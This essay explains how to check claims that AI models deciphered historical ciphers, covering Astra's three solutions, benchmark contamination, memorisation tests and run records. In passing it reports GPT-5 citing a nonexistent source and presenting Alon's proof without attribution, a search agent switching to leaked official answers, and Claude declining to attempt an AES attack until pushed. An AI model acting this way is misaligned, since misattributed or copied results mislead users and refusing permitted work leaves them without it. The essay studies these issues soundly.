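GPT-6 Astra avoided the search by trying a key already in print, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"), from a history of German military ciphers by J. Rives Childs. The word serves both stages. With repeated letters removed, it begins the square with T, R, U, P, E, and all 19 letters of the original word set the order of the columns.

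The message has 170 symbols, which fill eight rows of 19 and leave 18 for the ninth. Every column therefore has nine symbols, except the last, under G, which has eight. T is sixteenth in alphabetical order, so fifteen columns come before it, including the short one. They contain 14 × 9 + 8 = 134 symbols, and T's column starts with symbol 135, an A. R is thirteenth, and its column starts with symbol 108, a V. The pair AV stands for E, the first letter of EIN. A reader with the ciphertext can check the next pair, symbols 144 and 90, which should give I.

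The 170 symbols decode to 85 letters and digits, a German message that an English cruiser has reached Sevastopol, on a date ending in 4, and that a squadron of the Allies will follow on the 26th. The German has some faults. EINLIEG should be EINLIEF ("arrived"), and S4STEN should be a date such as 24STEN ("24th"). The operator used X as punctuation, but one X interrupts the phrase for "squadron of the Allies".

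These faults matter very little. Suppose Astra could have tried a thousand published keys and corrected any five of the 85 characters. The choice of key adds 10 bits of freedom and the corrections add 51, for a total of 61. If German is about as redundant as English, the message has around 300 bits of redundancy, so a wrong keyword would practically never produce this text.

Astra then checked the message against the logs of a British cruiser, HMS Canterbury. The ship arrived at Sevastopol on 24 November 1918, and an Allied squadron arrived on the 26th. It doesn't matter much whether Astra looked at the logs before or after deciphering, because the keyword determines all 85 characters and the logs could not have changed them.

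The one exception is the missing first digit of the cruiser's date. We know it is a 2 only from the logs, so they can't also confirm it. They do confirm the 4 and the 26. Two arbitrary dates would match the last digit of the first date about one time in ten and all of the second about one time in 27, so both would match by chance about once in 270. This match provides about 8 bits of evidence, compared with 300 from the language itself. Those 8 bits could settle whether a solution is right if the message is near its unicity distance, but for a long message with a strict rule, a match like this mainly shows that the message is genuine and correctly dated.

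The key's date is unexplained. Records show the Germans using TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG only from 9 December, twelve days after the message. Astra suggested that this was why nobody had solved the message, and a codebreaker who tried only the keys in force on 27 November would have missed this key. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), a Chinese article on AI codebreaking, calls the solution disputed because the dates don't match and nobody has independently reproduced it.

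The lack of a second check is a more serious objection than the odd date. A fluent German sentence would not come out by accident, whatever the date. Somebody might have misdated a December message, but it would hardly list November's ship arrivals by day without naming the month. More likely, the key's recorded starting date is wrong or incomplete, or one station began using the key early. A second check would be easy, since Childs's book has both the ciphertext and the key, and deciphering 170 symbols by hand takes an afternoon at most.

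### MVUEH and its fourteen-letter crib

The solver of the Enigma message that Weierud confirmed, known as MVUEH after its first group of letters, did take part of the plaintext from another record. A German unit sent the 82-letter message on 10 July 1941 to ask for its route of march. In 2017 Alex Shovkoplyas had broken another message from the same day, SIPVX, in which the sender gave the place name ROSENOW twice in a row. Astra suspected that the two messages were related and used those fourteen letters as a crib.

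How much such a crib helps depends on how many keys Enigma had. The operator chose three wheels from a set of five, put them in order and turned each to a starting letter. Each wheel also had a movable ring that determined when the next wheel turned. The left wheel had no next wheel to turn, so only two of the three rings affected how the machine enciphered a message. The operator also connected ten pairs of letters with cables. ACCU, a programmers' association, gives the number of ways to do that.

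| Part of the key | Settings | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of wheels | 60 | 5.9 |
| Starting positions | 17,576 | 14.1 |
| Two rings | 676 | 9.4 |
| Ten plug pairs | 150,738,274,937,250 | 47.1 |
| Total | about 1.1 × 10²³ | 76.5 |

With 3.53 bits of redundancy per letter, the unicity distance is about 22 letters. The case study *MVUEH*, posted by the user Carter Leffen, gives a smaller figure of 159 quintillion settings, or 67 bits. That figure assumes that the message's header is reliable and supplies the starting positions, so the solver needs only the daily settings.

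At 82 letters, the message is nearly four times the unicity distance, so a readable solution should be unique, but it was still hard to find. Ostwald and Weierud's *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts* (2017) reports that an earlier attack without cribs had left only a few messages unbroken, most of them short. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* has a page of failures, which it attributes to awkward plaintext and plug connections as well as length. MVUEH was also difficult because the copy of the ciphertext that people had been using contained several mistakes, which Weierud found. In addition, the left wheel, which seldom moves, turned at the 72nd letter, and the key had nothing in common with that day's other keys, not even the wheel order.

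A crib makes the search easier, but finding its letters in the decrypted text does not by itself show that the key is right. The chance that a wrong key turns a given fourteen letters of ciphertext into ROSENOWROSENOW is about 1 in 26¹⁴, or 1 in 6.5 × 10¹⁹. Enigma has 1.1 × 10²³ keys, so around 1,700 wrong ones should produce the crib at any given place in the message. The crib could go in 69 places, so about 115,000 wrong keys should produce it somewhere.

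A longer crib would change this. Each additional letter divides the number of wrong keys that fit by 26, so at about 17 letters, fewer than one wrong key should fit at a given place. Someone can therefore find an Enigma key that produces almost any short phrase they choose, but not a whole sentence.

The other 68 letters are therefore the test of the MVUEH key. They have about 240 bits of redundancy, and choosing among 115,000 keys uses up only 17, so the chance that any of the wrong keys would make them readable is about one in 10⁶⁷. Decrypted with MVUEH, they form a German request for the route of march and an immediate reply by radio, with what looks like the signature Waschbusch.

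Weierud found the plaintext of MVUEH almost identical to that of SIPVX, the message that supplied the crib. The crib does not explain the match, because Astra had used only fourteen letters of SIPVX to find the key, and the wheels and plugs determined the rest. Even if Astra had chosen the candidate most like SIPVX from 115,000, that could not explain agreement over whole phrases. The two texts also differ in ways a copy would not, since the operator typed *Btte* for *Bitte* ("please") in MVUEH and the signature occurs twice in SIPVX.

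The header provides a separate check on the key. An operator chose a secret starting position for each message and sent it enciphered in the header. The header of MVUEH is GTA KCI. With the wheels at GTA, the recovered key turns KCI into RWD, the position at which the message becomes readable. A wrong key would give the right three letters once in 17,576 tries. The test is a little weaker than that because the left ring doesn't affect the message, so a solver could choose whichever of its 26 settings matched the header. That makes the chance about one in 676, which is still useful support for the key.

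The condition of the original gave the solver some freedom too. The ciphertext survives in a published transcription of the received message and in a faint handwritten outgoing copy, and the two disagree in places. Someone had to choose between the readings, and knowing the expected plaintext makes it easier to choose wrongly. Letting the solver change any ten of the 82 letters would add 87 bits, for a total of about 164. The whole message supplies 289 bits, so the solution would still pass.

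In July 2026 Weierud announced that the German federal archives hold collections of radio messages from the same division, some in plain German. If one of the plain German messages is the request from Rosenow, it will be a record of the plaintext that does not depend on Astra or SIPVX.

### The 1809 letter to Marmont

The third solution has the longest text and the most detailed match, but its solver also had the most decisions to make. In March 1809 Austria was preparing to attack Napoleon, and General Auguste de Marmont was in Dalmatia, with Austrian territory between him and every other French army. On 16 March Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send Marmont an enciphered letter giving the positions of the French and allied forces. An enciphered letter to Marmont survives as a photograph in a 1969 French army journal. The letter has one line of plain French and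 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented signs.

*Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra read the cipher in about six hours. Astra worked from a photograph of 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, or about nineteen pixels for each sign. It cut the photograph into rows, transcribed them, and decided which of 175 different-looking marks were the same sign in slightly different handwriting. This gave a text of 1,300 cipher units written with 155 distinct signs. The cipher is homophonic, so common letters have several signs each. The historian Daniel Tant had already published the values of 33 signs, which cover 435 of the units, so Astra had to work out the other 865.

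Astra wrote a program that assigned trial letters to the unknown signs and repeatedly changed them, favoring versions whose groups of three to five letters were common in French. Some signs kept disrupting otherwise good French when read as letters, so Astra tried them as whole words. Twenty-nine turned out to be words such as *de*, *vous* and *général*. Astra then checked each proposed value everywhere else the sign occurred, and kept it only if it worked in every place.

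Church told Live Science, in *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, that there was "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output". A calculation for this letter supports him. Tant's table leaves 122 signs without values. If each could stand for any letter or any of a thousand common words, that is 10 bits a sign, or 1,220 bits altogether. The 865 units that Astra had to read supply about 3,050 bits of redundancy, so a wrong table would have no realistic chance of making them all readable.

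Church's argument fails as a general rule, though. AFIO's published text of Armstrong's 1808 letter is coherent and fits the period. AFIO's *We have a winner in the Armstrong Madison encrypted letter contest* (2025) also compares it with Armstrong's letters from 1804 and 1806, which share terms such as "ministry" and "neutral rights". But that solver could choose a word for almost every number, including words that Armstrong liked. In the Marmont letter, by contrast, a sign occurs more than eight times on average, so a value chosen to improve one sentence has to make sense in seven others. Only the rare signs, and perhaps a name or number that depends on one of them, may still be guesses.

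The deciphered letter matches Napoleon's order of 16 March almost item by item, in both numbers and sequence. According to DeepTech, the letter places about 40,000 Bavarians around Munich and Passau, about 30,000 Poles near the Vistula, threatening Cracow, and the Saxons near Dresden. It also gives the positions and strengths of the forces under Davout, Masséna and Oudinot. The solving program did not use the order as a crib, so a wrong table could produce this agreement only by accidentally giving the right troops, places and figures in the right sequence.

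One way outside knowledge could have got in was through the training text. The program learned French from Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont's own memoirs, and the memoirs could have pushed it towards the names and phrases of his campaigns. To test this, Church removed the memoirs and other texts from the Napoleonic period and ran the program again, and it recovered the same main content.

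That test did not cover the model itself. Napoleon's order has been in print since 1865 and may well have been in Astra's training data. Astra could then have recognised the subject halfway through and chosen values that led towards the known list of troops. This would be a serious objection if the message were short, but each value had to work throughout 24 rows. Church has also published the transcription, the table of signs and a script that regenerates the text, so anyone can check whether the table gives the troop list without knowing what was in Astra's training data.

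Church says Tomokiyo examined the solution. Tomokiyo marked the letter as solved on his list and changed its date from 1807 to 1809. DeepTech does not report whether he reran the script or compared the signs with the photograph. His approval is therefore an expert's judgement of the result, not a second solution like the one Selman received for Perwich's letter. The most useful further check would be for someone else to transcribe the photograph without seeing Astra's version, because the script repeats any mistakes in the transcription.

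The unenciphered line independently supports the new date. In it the writer mentions letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the current month. A reply to an order of 16 March would fit the last days of March, about two weeks before the Austrian invasion. This agreement helps to identify the letter, but it doesn't show that Astra's table is right, because the line could be read without the table.

One passage of the deciphered letter has words that the printed order leaves out. The editors of 1865 put dots where Napoleon told Marmont not to be intimidated by a handful of something. There the letter has *quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles*, "a few troops or a gathering of rabble". Astra could not have copied this from the edition. Eugène's staff rewrote the order instead of copying it, so the words may not be Napoleon's. If the manuscript of the order survives, a historian could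 check whether it has a similar insult where the edition has dots.

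## Finding out whether the answer was already available

Napoleon's order of March 1809 was in print long before GPT-6 Astra deciphered the letter to Marmont that follows it. A reader who accepts the decipherment may still ask how much of the work to credit to the model.

A model can arrive at a correct answer in three ways without working it out from scratch. In the invented case of the Harwich letter, written in cipher in 1781, a county journal might have printed the plaintext in 1931. If a scan of the journal was in the training data, the model may have given the text from memory. It may also have opened a web page with the article during the run. Or perhaps nobody had printed the plaintext, but an archive had published the sender's key with a different letter, and the model used that key to decipher the Harwich letter.

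Combining published information still takes work. Someone has to suspect that a key and a message belong together, try the key and handle the sender's mistakes, as Astra did with the German radio message of November 1918. But "a published key fits this message" is a smaller claim than "the model broke this cipher". Such a result gives reason to expect success only with other messages whose keys have been published.

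### The Erdős problems, October 2025

The best-known mistake of this kind concerns mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of questions for others to answer. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved.

In 2025 researchers began giving OpenAI's model GPT-5 problems that the site marked as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an account from a project led by OpenAI, describes how they sent the model a link to a problem or a screenshot of it and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. They started with problem 339, which concerns how many whole numbers are sums of distinct members of certain sets. The problem comes from a 100-page paper cited by about 700 later works, so a person would have needed a very long time to check them. GPT-5 Pro found a published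 solution on the first try.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke later posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said all of them had been open for decades.

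Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted their mistake. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had known what GPT-5 contributed but still used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either proving a theorem or looking one up.

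The researchers had asked GPT-5 for a literature search, and it gave them references. Weil's post was wrong about what the model had done, but some critics then overcorrected by blaming the model. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had scraped answers off the internet and presented them "as its own".

Some of the searches were also difficult:

- The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It proves a more general result in different vocabulary, and a reader has to check that one of its definitions is broad enough to cover the case.
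- For a partial result on problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about parts of a network whose points divide into two sides, with no links inside either side. The problem asks for a large set of unlinked points. GPT-5 added the missing step, which is to take the larger side.
- The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a paper from 1961, and most of the proof is in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer of the 1961 paper had overlooked it.

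Problem 750 is an example of joining published parts, though the step that joined them was easy.

The episode is a poor guide to what models could do a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI published supporting remarks by Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom himself with its announcement.

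### Searching for an earlier solution

Lists of unsolved ciphers, like Bloom's list of problems, depend on what their keepers have read. A reader of an announcement can search more widely:

1. Search for the letter by sender, recipient, date and archive, not by its modern nickname or its number on a list. The numbers of the Erdős problems date only from 2024, so they could not lead anyone to an older paper.
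2. Search for unusual phrases from the proposed plaintext, in the original spelling, in modern spelling and in translation. The sender's draft may survive, and an editor may have printed it without knowing that an enciphered copy existed.
3. Search for other letters between the same people, in case one of them comes with a key.
4. Ask a model with web access to find an earlier solution, tell it to ignore the label "unsolved", and check every reference it gives.

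A match shows that the answer is not new, though the model may still have worked it out alone. Finding no match is weaker evidence. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting failed searches by GPT-5 and other models on the Erdős site. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a failure a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. For example, if a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an earlier solution exists, and a careful search would find four out of five such solutions, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 8 percent.

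A solution may already be available even if experts have never heard of it. The same account describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how few checks of a certain kind would detect every clique (a group of points that are all linked to each other) in a network of n points. GPT-5 first gave an answer of roughly n and cited a nonexistent post on a question-and-answer website. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The two researchers then found a construction showing that this number is enough.

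They soon learned that Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. The model had apparently reproduced it from memory without naming the source. Nobody can rule out that it reached the argument independently, but a chance match in every step seems unlikely. GPT-5 Pro later brought up Alon's paper when asked directly what was known, a question they could have asked before celebrating.

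Searching the web for a cipher's plaintext is a better test of whether the model could have copied the answer than of whether the answer is new. A plaintext may exist only on paper, like the text of the fourth *Kryptos* passage in Sanborn's archive. The answer is then not new, but the model can't have copied it from the web. A model may also have seen an answer that a web search misses, because developers may train models on scanned books that search engines don't index.

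### Comparing dates with the training cut-off

Developers often state a training cut-off, the date at which a model's training data ends. A reader can compare it with the date the plaintext or key was first published. The model can't have memorised an answer published after the cut-off, though it may have found it on the web. It may have memorised an answer published earlier, but the date alone doesn't show that it did.

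A check for whether the answer was already available has to include near copies. The plaintext of the Enigma message MVUEH was new in 2026, but codebreakers had known the almost identical text of another message, SIPVX, since 2017. A model's stated training cutoff may also be unreliable. Musawi and Lu (2025) point out in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* that developers may keep training a model on newer material, and outsiders have almost no way to tell.

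Researchers use the same idea on whole sets of questions. If a model does better on questions from before its training cut-off than on later ones, they suspect that it memorised some of the older answers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They used a language model to turn mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period into 1,643 multi-step problems, then tested eight models on them. On average, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher after the cut-off than before it.

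A further test used abstracts from the same collection of papers, with important terms blanked out. This time the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after the cut-off. On papers from an earlier study, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower. The models could apparently make some use of memory when given the original wording but not when given a rewritten problem. A steady score across the cut-off therefore does not show that the papers were missing from the training data.

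Questions about very recent facts give a cleaner result. Those in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) are about obscure events from the previous 90 days. Without web access, every model scored below 2 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. People found the questions no harder than those in an older test of the same type. A tester can't use this method with a historical letter, but can write a new message and encipher it.

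### Asking for the plaintext without tools

A memorised text is in the model itself, so the model should sometimes be able to produce it without the web and without any codebreaking. A reader with access to the same version of the model can test this:

1. Start a new session with web search, programming tools and saved conversations switched off.
2. Describe the letter by sender, recipient, date and archive. Ask what it says, without giving the ciphertext.
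3. Give the first third of the plaintext and ask for the rest.
4. Give the whole plaintext with the names and numbers blanked out, and ask the model to fill them in.
5. Do the same with a famous solved cipher, which the model should know, and with a letter that nobody has published.

If the model continues the letter word for word, it has almost certainly stored the text. At 1.17 bits per letter, the estimate used for the unicity distance, there are about 120 trillion sensible ways to write the next forty letters. Matching a set phrase, such as "your most humble and obedient servant", is not evidence of this, because any model can predict it.

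The unpublished letter serves as a control because models are good at guessing. In the experiment with blanked-out abstracts, OpenAI's o4-mini filled 49.7 percent of the gaps correctly for papers from before its training cut-off and 49.0 percent for later ones, so nearly all of its success came from context. Correct guesses about the Harwich letter would be suspicious only if the model did clearly worse on the unpublished letter.

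A model that can't produce the plaintext may still have memorized it. Prompting it with the ciphertext or a partial decipherment might retrieve a text that the archive reference does not. Guruswami and Gopalan got Alon's proof from a model only after several wrong answers.

A second run with the ciphertext and programming tools, but still without the web, is also useful because a model may need to run a program to test millions of keys. Needing a program is not a sign that it copied anything. If the model succeeds offline, it did not need a web page. If it succeeds only with web access, it found something useful there, which could be the answer or just a good dictionary of the period.

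### Statistical tests for memorised test sets

Testers who can see the probabilities that a model gives to a text can use another method. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version, which relies on the fact that people often publish test questions in an arbitrary order. A model should give the published order no higher probability than any other order of the same questions, but training on the published file may raise that probability.

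The tester calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions m times and calculates the probability of each new version. If k of the shuffled files score at least as high as the original, then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the original, p is 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would give a result that extreme only once in a hundred tests. More certainty requires more shuffles, and each one requires running the whole file through the model again. A version of the test that splits the file into pieces is faster and more sensitive.

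The method can't show whether a model memorised a single letter, because the sentences of a letter have a meaningful order. It could help test whether a model had trained on a published collection of solved ciphers, if the collection was in random order. A low p-value would be evidence of that training, but it wouldn't show that the model had used the collection to solve a particular cipher.

Later tests often change the questions instead, by rewording them or writing new ones of the same type, and check whether the score drops. Zhang and colleagues report that most of these studies found a drop. Researchers usually take this as a sign of memorisation, although unfamiliar wording may also lower a model's score. For models with public training data, searching that data directly is better. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* looks for test questions in several open collections of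 training text. A similar search could look for a phrase from a plaintext, but most leading developers keep their training data secret.

### Changing the key and the text

A memorised solution helps only with the text or key that it contains. Someone who has the accepted plaintext and the deciphering rule can therefore make new messages that differ from the original in one respect at a time:

| Text | Key | What stored knowledge could help |
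|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | The solution, the plaintext or the key |
| Original | New | The plaintext |
| New | Original | The key |
| New | New | Neither |

The tester gives each message to the model many times with web search off. Suppose the model deciphers the original text under a new key in 16 of 20 runs, but a new text under a new key in only 6 of 20. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 such tests, so the model had probably stored the original text. If it instead deciphers both texts often under the original key but rarely under new keys, it had probably stored the key. Eighty runs as long as the one that solved Urquhart's Distich would take about 59 hours if done one after another.

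If the model does equally well on all four messages, it can read messages of this kind without having memorized the answer. It may still have used a memorized answer in the announced run. The tester also has to use the same version of the model as in that run, because a later version may have been trained on the announcement.

The new messages must be as hard as the old one, with the same kind of key and about as many copying errors. A less obvious problem is that, in experiments with shift ciphers, language models were better at producing ordinary text than strange text, even though a fixed rule determines every letter.

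### What the shift-cipher experiments found

Undoing a shift cipher, like the smuggler's, takes nearly the same work for any of the 25 shifts, but some shifts are far more common on the internet. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and explanations of ciphers tend to use 1 or Julius Caesar's shift of 3. A solver that relies on memory should do best on these common shifts, while one that follows the rule should do about equally well on all 25.

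R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They enciphered 100 ordinary sentences with each shift, told the models which shift they had used, and gave an example. GPT-4 deciphered 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3, and at least 50 percent with a shift of 13. It deciphered less than 3 percent with any other shift, including 2 percent with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 deciphered 21 percent with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

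Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were fluent. With a shift of 8, one sentence should have read "But this time, there may also be another reason", but GPT-4 gave "Say what you, think and then be silent."

The probability of the answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 did worse when the researchers replaced some words with less likely ones. GPT-4 turned "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users".

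The models in those tests mostly had to answer at once. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 write out each letter before answering. They tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter strings in five groups, from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's average accuracy rose from almost zero to 32 percent. It did better with small shifts and with shifts close to 26, where moving a letter many places back gives the same result as moving it a few places forward. A model that had only memorised answers would not show this pattern. But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps.

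When GPT-4 was asked to decode text in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, it got 70 of 100 common words right but only 26 of 100 nonsense strings. In 55 of those 70 correct answers, the letters it wrote in its intermediate steps were wrong. It had apparently corrected them to a familiar word or gone straight from the ciphertext to a remembered answer. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was partly reasoning, with errors, and partly relying on memory and on what looked probable.

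Models trained to reason at length did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable texts to 92 percent for the most probable. It did about as well with a shift of 12, which is rare, as with 13 when the texts were probable, but worse with 12 when they were less probable.

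Musawi and Lu varied both the shift and the text, much as in the table above. GPT-4o deciphered every ordinary text with a shift of 3, 80 percent with a shift of 6 and 68 percent with a shift of 9. With nonsense words, it deciphered 28, 40 and 32 percent at the same shifts. Musawi and Lu attribute the gaps to contamination. The gap between shifts supports this, but the gap between ordinary and nonsense texts has another explanation. A model that prefers probable words will fail on nonsense even if it has never seen any of the texts.

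By 2025 the difference between shifts had almost disappeared in the best reasoning models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) repeated the task with 25 words from the most common group for each of the 25 shifts. When simply asked to think step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting got 98.4 percent right, all but 10 of 625 words. Even if all ten mistakes had been with one shift, it would still have got 15 of that shift's 25 words right. GPT-4o scored 79.5 percent and the largest Llama 3.1 model 44.2 percent. The experiment did not include nonsense words, so it doesn't show whether o3-mini still favoured probable answers.

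It also shows how easily a tester can mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability. The same o3-mini scored only 24.6 percent when the instructions asked for a strategy first. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to answers in the wrong format.

*CipherBank* (2025) tested models on classical ciphers, and all of them, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong in Vigenère messages. This fits the earlier results, because names are hard to predict from context. Names are also often what a historian most wants from a letter. The models of late 2026 are far stronger and can avoid the problem by writing a program that applies a rule exactly. But when a model uses judgment to fill in a damaged or uncertain sign, a reader should still look closely at any familiar name.

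### The pages the model opened

If the user saved a list of the pages the model opened, a reader can check them for the answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* for three search agents made by Perplexity. They gave the agents questions from three public tests and checked whether the agents had come across copies of those tests on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data.

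Agents found the official answers online for about 3.4 percent of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test written by experts, about 1 percent of those in a test of simple facts, and 2 to 4 percent of those in a science test. One agent compared its own answer with the official one and switched. To see whether the copies had made a difference, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. Since so few questions were affected, a drop of 15 points on them would change the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. But when a claim is about a single cipher, finding the answer online could account for the whole result.

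Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three kinds of leak. An agent may get search results from sites that host tests, open a page with the question, or open a page with both the question and the answer. They tested Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. In the worst set, from Indian entrance exams, it opened a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On those questions, its current answer was right 19 percent of the time just before it opened the page and 79 percent of the time one step later.

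The other two kinds of leak had no consistent effect. For a cipher, this means a visit to a page about the Harwich letter is suspicious only if the page contains the plaintext, the key or a large part of either. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent.

A model that opened a page with the full answer may have been able to succeed without it. Gemini Deep Research opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical exam and answered 99 of the 100 correctly. It got 97 right without web search, so those pages can explain very few of its correct answers. However, a model that starts with no key is much less likely to solve an old cipher alone. The order of events also matters. If the model opened the 1931 article after writing down a working key, it may only have been checking its result.

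The clearest test is to run the model again without access to the page. This is harder once someone has announced the solution on the web. Limiting a search to pages from before a certain date does not reliably exclude later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested such date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The filters let through pages with important later information for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

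Wang and colleagues recommend a closed collection of sources instead. For the Harwich letter, a tester could give the model the ciphertext, a folder of other letters from the 1780s and a programming tool, but no web access.

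## What the run record and the model's own explanation show

A rerun under controlled conditions shows what a model can do. To find out what it did on the day it solved the cipher, a reader needs the run record, and the list of pages it opened is only one part of that. To support the claim that the model found the answer, a record should contain:

- The exact version of the model, its settings and tools, and any notes saved from earlier sessions.
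- Every message from a person, in order, including messages that only encouraged the model or rejected an answer.
- Every web search and every page opened, with the time.
- Every program the model wrote, with its output.
- The messages between agents, if several worked together.
- Every restart and failed run.

In the Harwich example, the messages would show that the user had suggested the regimental motto. The timestamps would show whether the model had a working key before it opened the 1931 article. Failed runs matter because a user who watches the model misread a sign in three runs may correct the transcription before the fourth, and that run will then look unaided.

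The programs are the easiest part to check because anyone can rerun them. A program that tries 100,000 phrases and ranks the motto first will do the same on another computer. Rerunning it proves that the search works as described, though not that the model wrote the program. A saved conversation is harder to check because it is a text file that anyone could edit.

Most announcements include much less. Jaff reports not having intervened while Claude Fable 5.1 solved Urquhart's Distich, but describes the prompts without printing them and publishes no transcript. Jaff had also spent several months trying to get other models to solve an important cipher, without a verified solution, and had presumably learned something about how to ask. The model's summary of its work on the longer Octastich mentions a subagent, a helper that searched library collections for page images, and a file of notes on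 famous ciphers that the model had updated. A full record would include the helper's searches and the earlier contents of that file. Anyone can check the solution with the book, so these gaps don't cast doubt on it, but the only evidence that nobody helped is Jaff's word.

### Dividing the credit for two attacks

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks on modern cryptography by the model Claude Mythos Preview and prints the messages that a researcher sent during one of them, including the typing errors.

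That attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. One stage of the best earlier attack on seven rounds tried 256 possible values and looked each one up in a huge table. Mythos designed a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whichever value is right, so the attacker no longer has to guess the value. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some other savings it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

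At first Claude did not try, and ended its early runs by writing that AES was too well studied for anyone to find an easy weakness. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to demand new ideas, and found some for a six-round version. The researcher asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" The researcher then sent three more messages: one while the model was still looking for simple attacks, one when it was going to switch to another cipher, and one that night to encourage it. The model found the main idea three days later and finished the attack a few days after that, by which time it had written a billion tokens.

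Anthropic describes this discovery as "fully" autonomous in one place and "almost entirely" autonomous in another. The printed messages fit the second description better. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Willison (2026) sums up the main human contribution as encouraging the model not to give up. That is fair, but the researcher also chose the seven-round target, refused to let the model change it, and insisted on a result worth publishing. None of the printed messages contains a cryptographic idea.

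In the early runs, which lacked the encouragement, the model stopped, so the encouragement was probably necessary. The comparison is rough, because the number of early runs isn't given and the model's instructions also changed. A good thesis supervisor does much the same for a student by picking a hard problem and not accepting an easier one. People credit the student with the proof and the supervisor with the supervision, and credit for the AES attack can be divided the same way.

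The other attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Mythos found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on, which cut the expected work of recovering a key of the smallest size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The person in charge was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and, according to Anthropic, mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. One of the model's agents rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. A record of only the second agent's output would omit the rejection, which shows how close the run came to missing the idea.

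With a cipher, a reader can sometimes measure a hint by how many keys it rules out. Telling the model to "keep going" rules out none, picking the best of 16 proposed readings contributes at most four bits of information, and naming the regimental motto may give away the entire key.

The bit count can mislead, though. In Shapiro's example of a 16-letter Vigenère key, the hint "the key is probably a phrase" removes 56.5 bits, three times as many as then naming the phrase. But a competent solver would try phrases anyway, so the first hint may have saved almost no work, while naming the phrase ended the search. Readers need to know what the model was already trying to judge how much a hint helped, which is another reason to keep the failed attempts.

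### Models that cheat

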